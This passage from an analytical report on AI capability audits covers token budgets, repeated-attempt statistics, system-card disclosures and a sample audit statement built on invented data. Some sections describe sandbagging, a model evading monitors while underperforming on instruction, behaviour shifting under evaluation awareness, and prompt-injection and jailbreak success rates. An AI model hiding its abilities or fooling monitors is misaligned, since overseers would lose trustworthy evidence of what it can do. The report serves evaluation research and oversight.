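The token cap also affects estimates of a model's time horizon, defined here as the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete 80% of the time. AISI estimates that the strongest models' horizon rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, they would double about every 2.9 months at the larger one.

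The exact figures are uncertain. In May, the AI Security Institute wrote that the longest task in its collection took 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate is an extrapolation unless the institute has since added longer tasks. It also reported that Mythos Preview, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, solved all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. That is hard to reconcile with a two-hour horizon at the same budget.

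AISI's method may explain part of the difference. AISI estimates success at 2.5 million tokens by counting a run as a failure if it had not succeeded by then. An agent with 50 million tokens available may use them less sparingly than one that knows it has only 2.5 million. The method can therefore underestimate how often the agent would succeed under a real cap, which would exaggerate the benefit of a larger budget.

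AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token cap to compare models over time, while acknowledging that it understates their ability. That cap would be a poor choice for an audit of what a model can do, unless the audit represents someone who couldn't pay for more tokens.

### Where more tokens made little difference

METR, a non-profit that measures the length of software tasks AI agents can complete, got a different result. When it raised the budget of Claude Opus 4.5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the model's time horizon barely changed. This was a preliminary test of one model from 2025, but it agrees with the small gain that McFadyen and colleagues found on SWE-Bench Pro.

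METR ran the test because the agent's success rate was still rising at the original cap. A rising curve therefore doesn't guarantee that a larger budget will help. The agent could see how many tokens it had left, and METR notes that agents with too few tokens may rush to submit their work at the end. This rush makes the curve jump just before the cap.

*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) found that agents training other models improved early and then levelled off. On a school mathematics benchmark, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On harder tasks, extra tokens helped the agents refine their original strategy but not find a better one.

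AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. This would explain the contrast between hacking and HealthBench, but not METR's result, since software agents can also run their programs. Perhaps 8 million tokens were already enough for Opus 4.5 to solve nearly everything it could.

### Deciding when the budget is large enough

The simplest check is to record why each run ended. On SWE-Bench Pro with feedback, 68.7% of runs succeeded, 31.0% ended in repeated answers and 0.3% hit the token cap. If nothing else had changed, a higher cap could have added at most 0.3 percentage points. On TerminalBench, 13.2% of runs hit the cap, so raising it could have helped much more. The auditor should also read some of the failures. METR found correct answers that its scoring software had rejected because of extra spaces or line breaks.

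McFadyen and colleagues also measure the slope of the success curve at the cap:

slope = (success at the cap − success at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2.

The slope is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If success rises from 40% at 5 million tokens to 43% at 10 million, the slope is about 10. The researchers call a curve flat if its slope is below 1, which means success rises by less than 0.3 points over the last doubling of tokens.

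By this test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench, and all ten were still improving on AISI's 71 separate hacking puzzles. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual budget. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it got stuck, while Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the attack.

Such a low threshold is sensitive to chance. With 100 tasks and five runs each, one success in the second half of the budget gives a slope of 0.7, and two give 1.3, so one run can change whether the curve counts as flat. With FrontierMath's 12 tasks, one late success gives a slope of 5.5.

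The slope can also be zero just before a model starts to succeed. If an auditor had stopped The Last Ones at 20 million tokens and counted only complete attacks, the curve would have been flat at zero, although some models finished with larger budgets. Counting completed steps would have shown their progress.

AISI is working on a "minimum informative budget". It would find this budget by checking whether a model's reach has stopped rising with more tokens. Reach is the share of tasks the model can solve at all, so it does not rise when the model becomes more reliable at tasks it could already solve. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within reach if at least two runs solve it, to exclude lucky successes. But a model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each run would meet this standard in only 8% of five-run tests. An auditor looking for rare successes needs more runs before concluding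 that reach has levelled off.

Cost per success shows which cap produces successes most cheaply. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* defines it as the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. In one of its hacking tests, runs cost $3.81 on average and the model succeeded in 1.7% of them, so a success cost $224 on average. Spending $224 would give about a 64% chance of at least one success.

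These estimates can be very uncertain. In Irregular's other example, the success rate was 4.16% and the cost per success was $965. That rate is consistent with one success in 24 runs, in which case the 95% confidence interval for the cost per success would run from about $190 to $38,000.

The measure is usually lowest at an intermediate cap. With a low cap, successes are rare, so each one takes many tokens on average. With a very high cap, most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. If every run in the earlier example used its full allowance, a success would take an average of 200 million tokens with a 2 million cap, 100 million with a 10 million cap, and 200 million with a 50 million cap.

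A 10-million-token cap would therefore be the most efficient of the three for someone who can keep trying. But it would not show the most the agent can do in one run, and it would miss any task that needs more than 10 million tokens. An auditor can use the most efficient cap for most runs, then add some much longer ones to look for late successes.

If no run succeeds, the auditor doesn't know the cost per success but can still estimate a lower limit. The average cost of a success is at least about a third of the total spent, by the 3/n rule of thumb. After $10,000 without a success, it is probably at least $3,300 under the same conditions. Irregular recommends reporting the amount spent on unsolved tasks, since failure after $10,000 is much stronger evidence than failure after $2.

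### When the model may be holding back

These budget studies show that ordinary agents often need more tokens than evaluators allow. None of them tested a model known to be hiding an ability, so they don't show whether a larger budget would reveal a hidden ability.

A sandbagging agent could give a poor answer early and repeat it, or do unproductive work until its tokens ran out. Either way, its success curve could stay flat, and it would pass the slope test and the check on reach. Most unsuccessful runs by ordinary models also ended in repeated answers, so repetition is not a useful sign of sandbagging. A direct experiment would be to run a password-locked model at several token budgets, with and without its password. If only the unlocked model improved, extra tokens alone would not overcome the lock.

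An unlearned model can succeed on a long run without having retained any of the removed knowledge. If it has internet access, it can look up the missing facts, and if it can run experiments, it may rediscover them. The control model, which was never trained on those facts, therefore needs the same tools as the audited model.

If the auditor suspects sandbagging and can train the model, it makes sense to fine-tune it on a few correct examples and then repeat the longer runs. If the audited model then improves at every budget and the control does not, the earlier plateau probably came from sandbagging, which a larger token budget would not have fixed.

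## What developers and evaluators report

The public learns how hard evaluators have searched for a dangerous capability mainly from system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models to describe their tests and safeguards. Anthropic usually reports the number of attempts for tests of how well a model resists attacks, but sometimes omits it for tests of what the model can do.

A model's name doesn't always show what the evaluators tested. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, worked the same way. A capability missing from Fable may therefore be available to an approved user of Mythos.

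### Capability tests at Anthropic

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models describes tests of dangerous skills in biology, hacking and political manipulation. In the table, "not stated" means the text describing the test gives no figure. Anthropic's earlier cards describe some of the biology tests in more detail.

| Test | Attempts per task | Main score | Limit per attempt | Version tested | Uncertainty |
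|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological agents (three tests) | Not stated | Average, or number of pathogens passed | Not stated | Helpful-only for several scores | 95% intervals for two tests |
| RNA sequence design | 8 | Average | 2 hours of tool use, 1 million tokens | Final | Individual runs plotted |
| Predicting which virus shells assemble | 8 per set-up | Average | 24 hours of tool use, 2 million tokens | Final | Individual runs plotted |
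| ExploitBench (flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine) | 10 | Average steps completed, total exploits | 300 turns | Safeguards off | Not stated |
| Firefox 147 (flaws in a browser) | 5 | Share of runs | Not stated | Safeguards off | Not stated |
| OSS-Fuzz (flaws in open-source software) | Not stated | Share of runs, number of top scores | Not stated | Safeguards off | Not stated |
| ExploitGym (869 known flaws) | Not stated | Number of exploits | 2 or 6 hours | Safeguards off | Not stated |
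| Influence campaigns | 8 per difficulty level | Median | Not stated | Helpful-only | Not stated |

None of the main scores is a standard pass@k. Anthropic doesn't give the number of prompts it tried for these tests or describe fine-tuning the model for them. ExploitBench is a partial exception, because in half the runs the software prompted the model to keep trying if it stopped before it had a complete exploit. This raised the average from 11.8 to 12.6 of 16 steps.

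Anthropic did optimise prompts for a different kind of test, in which a model has to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. To make the comparison fair, it ran an equivalent prompt search on an older model, Mythos Preview. An auditor should do the same for a never-trained control.

Results also depend on which version of the model is tested. Anthropic turned off the safety classifiers for the hacking tests, but this does not remove the refusals a model learned in training. To avoid those refusals, Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version, which has little or no training to refuse harmful requests. Even this version occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks. Anthropic also suspects it is somewhat worse than the released model at open-ended research, so removing refusals could make a model look less capable in other ways.

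### What an average leaves out

The Firefox test shows how much information an average can lose. Claude Opus 5 wrote a working exploit in 131 of 250 runs, with five runs for each of 50 groups of crashes. Those successes could have come from as few as 27 groups or from all 50, so the share of groups with at least one success in five attempts could be anywhere from 54% to 100%. The published total of 52.4% doesn't narrow this range, but the number of successes in each group would give the exact share.

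The number of attempts also matters when a developer counts the tasks on which a model succeeded at least once. One biology test checks whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening used by companies that make DNA. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria only once, for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic's lower level of concern requires success with all ten. If the model had a 5% chance per attempt with each pathogen, it would succeed with about one of the ten given two attempts at each, and about nine given 50. Without the number of attempts, readers can't tell how far the model was from the threshold. Anthropic plans to retire the test because it doubts that a high score means the designs would work.

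In the RNA test, Anthropic compares the model's average over eight runs with the scores of 57 people. Its higher threshold requires the average to beat the best person's score. Mythos 5.1's average didn't do so on the prediction part of the test, but one of its eight runs did. With so few runs, the true share of runs that would beat the best person's score could be anywhere from 0.3% to 53%.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 can't replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. It relied heavily on the judgement of specialists who worked with the model, which is reasonable because open-ended research has no simple pass mark. Anthropic also says that gaps in the model's ideas and knowledge remain "even with persistent effort", but not how many hours or prompts this effort involved.

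The same problem affects the newer 5.2 models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), a regular commentator on AI, quotes results from exercises that gave people 16 hours to complete a research task with the model. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without it, and in another, 14 of 16 said the same. Yet no submission in the biology scenario has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model stays below the threshold, but asks what result would have crossed it.

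### Outside evaluators and hidden underperformance

METR also assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release, to judge how far the model could automate AI research. METR had access to the model for ten business days, half the time the EU Code describes as appropriate for most evaluations. It called its assessment preliminary and tested the model on only three tasks or datasets. It relied mainly on a questionnaire, an interview and scores from 212 benchmarks, all supplied by Anthropic.

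METR believes the model is "likely unable to fully and reliably automate" research projects lasting several weeks, and says which skills seem to be missing. But its published statement doesn't give the number of attempts, and METR relied partly on information it could not disclose. Readers therefore can't recalculate the results and have to rely more on METR's judgement.

How much an evaluator can trust a low score also depends on whether the model was trying. Anthropic reports little sign of sandbagging in Mythos 5.1, but also found the model better than most of its predecessors at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers instructed Astra to underperform on evaluations, it could do so without its monitors detecting it. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning. The result doesn't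 show that Astra underperforms without instructions, but it makes reasoning with no sign of sandbagging weaker evidence that a model did its best.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic's judge linked this recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from one behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. The transcripts come from tests of conduct, not capability, so the figures do not show that the model hid any skills, but they suggest that a capability audit should include a similar check.

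### Attack results by number of attempts

Developers report repeated attempts much more fully for prompt injection (instructions hidden in what an agent reads). In an earlier card, Anthropic reported that without safeguards, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Reporting only the first figure would have hidden most of the risk posed by a persistent attacker, and the same would have been true for Opus 4.5.

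Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success. In one test, Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, 9.3% of attempts succeeded, but 31 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. With an added safeguard that inspects what the agent reads, the figures fell to 2.1% of attempts and 18 scenarios. The safeguard cut successful attempts by more than three quarters, but scenarios with at least one success by less than half.

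The two measures can also rank models differently. In computer-use tests without the added safeguard, 3.6% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without extended thinking, compared with 2.5% against Fable 5 with thinking. But the attacker succeeded at least once in four of 14 scenarios against Opus 5 and in six against Fable 5. With only 14 scenarios, this difference could easily be due to chance. Even so, a company could make either model look safer by choosing which measure to publish.

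OpenAI also reports results for jailbreaks that develop over several messages, broken down by the number of attempts the attacker gets. It counts the model as successful at n attempts only if the model avoids giving unsafe help in all of them, so the success rate is 1 minus the attacker's pass@n. For a separate set of fixed jailbreak prompts, OpenAI reports the share that the model refused, with 95% confidence intervals.

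Reports on safeguard tests often state how much effort the testers spent. The company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1, close to the 80 hours assumed earlier for a patient individual. Its testers got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they got one by also using a less capable model. An audit that gives its attacker only one model would miss exploits of this kind.

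In a test of agents using a web browser, Fable 5.1 with its strongest safeguards faced ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, and none succeeded. The 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate per attempt is about 0.3% averaged over these scenarios, but 26% for any one scenario chosen in advance.

Anthropic calls some of its attack tests "deliberately permissive". The attacker trains on the same scenarios it later attacks. A real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and may not get 200 attempts before someone notices. The results are therefore useful as a stress test but don't predict how often real attacks will succeed.

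Someone who privately asks an open-weight model for help with a task does not run this risk of detection. Yet developers publish results for 200 attempts for attacks, where repetition is more likely to alert someone, rather than for capabilities. One explanation is that a single successful attack plainly counts as a failure of the defence, while people usually think of a capability as something a model can do reliably. That distinction makes little sense for a misuse audit if the user can recognise a success.

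### Why figures from different cards don't match

When Anthropic released Opus 5, it reported attack success rates of 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. The gap between these figures and the 78.6% for Opus 4.6 with 200 attempts does not by itself show progress. The Opus 5 tests allowed far fewer attempts and used a different benchmark, which included attacks on coding and other tools as well as graphical interfaces.

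Figures for the same model can change when the benchmark does. Anthropic's September card gives Opus 5 success rates of 0.4% with one attempt and 4.8% with 15, on a version of the benchmark enlarged by nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% with 15 attempts on the same version, so attacks succeeded about a fifth as often against it as against Opus 5. Comparing Fable 5.1's score with the older figure for Opus 5 would wrongly suggest that they succeeded half as often.

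A company's choice of attacks can favour newer models. Gray Swan built a benchmark from attacks used in competitions against particular models. Those models tend to do worse on it, so Anthropic left them out of its comparison. OpenAI expected earlier GPT models to score badly on its fixed jailbreak prompts because the prompts came from attackers trying to break those models.

A stronger attacker can reverse the ranking of two models by attack success rate. Gray Swan's older coding attacker succeeded in 9.3% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 2.7% against Opus 5 with thinking. Its newer attacker succeeded in 56.9% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 90.9% against Opus 5 with thinking. Neither set of figures shows which model is safer in general.

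They also don't show how robust Fable 5.1, the model named in the table, is on its own. When its classifiers flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the test with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 served 95% of the requests that received a valid response. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The overall rate is still a fair measure of the product that customers use.

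Comparisons between companies are harder still because their tests use different attackers, tasks and safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of queries in an internal prompt-injection test, so 0.21% of attacks succeeded, which looks similar to the 0.1% for Fable 5.1 with one attempt. OpenAI's average also gives little information about persistent attackers. With 200 independent attempts per case, their success rate could be anywhere from 0.21% to 34%, depending on how much the success rate per attempt varies between cases.

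Both companies have also corrected results because of wrong settings. Gray Swan found that runs it had labelled "without thinking" had used thinking, because the default in Anthropic's software had changed. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench after finding a misconfiguration. Readers can catch such errors only if evaluators publish the settings with the scores.

### What guidance asks for

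In January 2026, NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2), a draft guide. NIST described the practices in it as voluntary and preliminary, and invited comments until 31 March. An international group of government evaluators was still citing the draft in July.

According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST suggests that evaluators qualify their claims and publish results for individual tasks as well as averages. NIST describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, and treats the number of trials per task as a setting that evaluators choose by weighing cost against uncertainty.

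The Princeton researchers want repeated trials to be a basic requirement. In a study of 14 models, they ran each task five times and found that a model's reliability can lag behind its accuracy. Two models with the same average may fail in different ways, one always on the same tasks and the other on different tasks each time. The researchers recommend publishing the worst outcomes and how much results vary on each task.

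An agent that succeeds in 70% of attempts has only a 17% chance of succeeding five times in a row, which matters to a company that wants to rely on it. An auditor looking for a dangerous skill is instead concerned with the chance that it succeeds at least once, which is 99.8%. Evaluators can estimate both chances from the number of successes on each task. But five runs are far too few to rule out a capability, because five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%.

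The most detailed advice on elicitation comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, published in July 2026. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. It asks evaluators to document:

- temperature, top-p, reasoning effort and the company serving the model
- the number of trials and the way they combine them, such as an average or pass@k
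- which safeguards were on, and any attempts to bypass them
- every change to the prompts, including settings they later rejected
- the uncertainty of the results and any sign that the model recognised the test.

The network also wants evaluators to choose prompts on one set of tasks and report results on another. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and the rest for the final evaluation. This can leave very few tasks for showing that a capability is absent. With 50 tasks, the final set would contain only 10 to 15. If these were a random sample and the model solved none of them, up to 26% of similar tasks could still be solvable (at 95% confidence) with 10 tasks in the set, or 18% with 15. An auditor who wants to know whether any prompt works should also report successes on the tuning tasks.

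This guidance leaves out much of what a capability audit needs. The network excludes red-teaming, the interpretation of results and tests of agents, though it says many of its practices also apply to agents. It sets no minimum number of attempts and doesn't ask for an upper limit on pass@k after a run of failures. An evaluator could therefore follow the guidance closely and still draw too strong a conclusion from 100 failed attempts.

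### Reasons to disclose less

Cost is a serious objection to requiring more runs, especially for agents. Smaller evaluators may not be able to afford hundreds of long runs, and the International Network leaves open which practices they should prioritise. But they can still report the runs they have done. Evaluation software normally records every run, so publishing the number of successes on each task costs very little. An evaluator who can afford only ten runs can say so and give the wide upper limit that results from so few.

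Another objection is that detailed disclosure makes comparisons harder. If each company uses the prompts, budget and software that suit its own model, readers have no common standard for comparing results. A company that makes 1,000 attempts may also look more reckless than a competitor that makes ten, because it is more likely to find a dangerous capability. This gives companies a reason to make fewer attempts.

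Publishing results at several values of k would remove some of that penalty. A company could report pass@1 and pass@10 under standard conditions, and then its best result at the largest budget it tested. The International Network similarly says that scoring should always be the same for every model, but that prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. Companies would still need to use the same tasks for their results to be comparable.

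The strongest objection is that the details could help attackers. Anyone could reuse a successful prompt for a dangerous task, and attackers could use even a list of tasks that a model nearly completes to decide where to concentrate. Evaluators also keep questions private so that developers can't train models on the answers, even by accident. Anthropic's RNA test uses unpublished sequences for this reason.

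Most of the figures that readers need, such as the number of attempts, the token limit and the number of prompts, reveal little about how to obtain a dangerous answer. Evaluators can replace the names of sensitive tasks with numbers and still publish the successes on each one. Attackers would learn from a high pass@10,000 that persistence works, but Anthropic and OpenAI already accept a similar risk when they publish attack results for many attempts.

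When prompts and transcripts are too dangerous to publish, a developer can give an outside evaluator full access to confirm the figures. Anthropic's arrangement with METR was a limited version of this. Such a review would be more useful if the evaluator also published the number of attempts behind its conclusions and said which parts it had checked itself.

### A model audit statement

The statement below uses invented data. A developer has tried to remove knowledge of a secret industrial process from a model and wants to know whether someone can still extract that knowledge by prompting.

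| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Example-4, version of 15 October 2026, after unlearning. Helpful-only version, with safety classifiers and fallback model off |
| Person represented | One person with 80 hours, no training access, and about an hour needed to check each answer. k = 100, rounded up from 80 |
| Tasks | 20 questions about the process, chosen by hand, with written answers that are hard to guess |
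| Prompts | 50 wordings: 30 written by hand and 20 from an automated search on ten other questions (8,000 queries) |
| Samples | 260 per wording for each question, or 13,000 per question and 260,000 in total. Number fixed in advance, caching off |
| Decoding | Temperature 1, no top-p limit |
| Tokens | At most 4,000 per answer, 1,000 on average. The limit cut off 0.2% of answers |
| Tools and feedback | No tools. No feedback to the model, and no memory between attempts |
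| Auditors' time | 80 hours on prompts and 40 on checking the grader and reading answers |
| Grader | Recognised 270 of 300 known correct answers (90%) |
| Result | No correct answers |
| Never-trained control | Same prompts, settings and number of samples: no correct answers |
| Original model, before unlearning | 1,220 of 2,000 answers correct (61%) |
| Training access | Fine-tuning on eight correct answers about other parts of the process. Afterwards, the audited model gave 412 correct answers out of 2,000 and the control gave none |
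| Upper limit | pass@100 of at most 5% for every one of the 20 questions, with 95% confidence |

At the earlier price of 0.3 cents per answer, the samples would cost about $780, and those from the control the same again.

Prompting alone does not elicit the answers to these 20 questions within the stated budget. But the knowledge is still in the model. Fine-tuning on eight examples restored about a fifth of the answers, and the examples are unlikely to have taught them, because the control failed after the same training. The finding about prompting therefore does not apply to anyone who can train the model.

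The 5% limit assumes that the person spreads their attempts evenly over the 50 wordings. If they used only the best wording, the same results would be consistent with a pass@100 of more than 90%. If they could check 1,000 answers instead of 100, the limit would rise to 40% even with the attempts spread evenly. The limit also assumes that the model did not hold back because it recognised the test. The fine-tuning result shows that the model had hidden knowledge, but not whether unlearning had suppressed it or the model was deliberately avoiding the answers.

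The auditors will reopen the conclusion if:

- the developer changes the model, gives it tools or a higher token limit, offers fine-tuning to customers or releases the weights
- someone finds a quicker way to check answers, so that 100 attempts no longer represent what one person can do
- anyone obtains a confirmed correct answer with a new wording, and the never-trained control does not produce it as often
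- new evidence suggests that the model answers differently when it recognises a test
- a review of the records finds that the grader missed more than 10% of correct answers.
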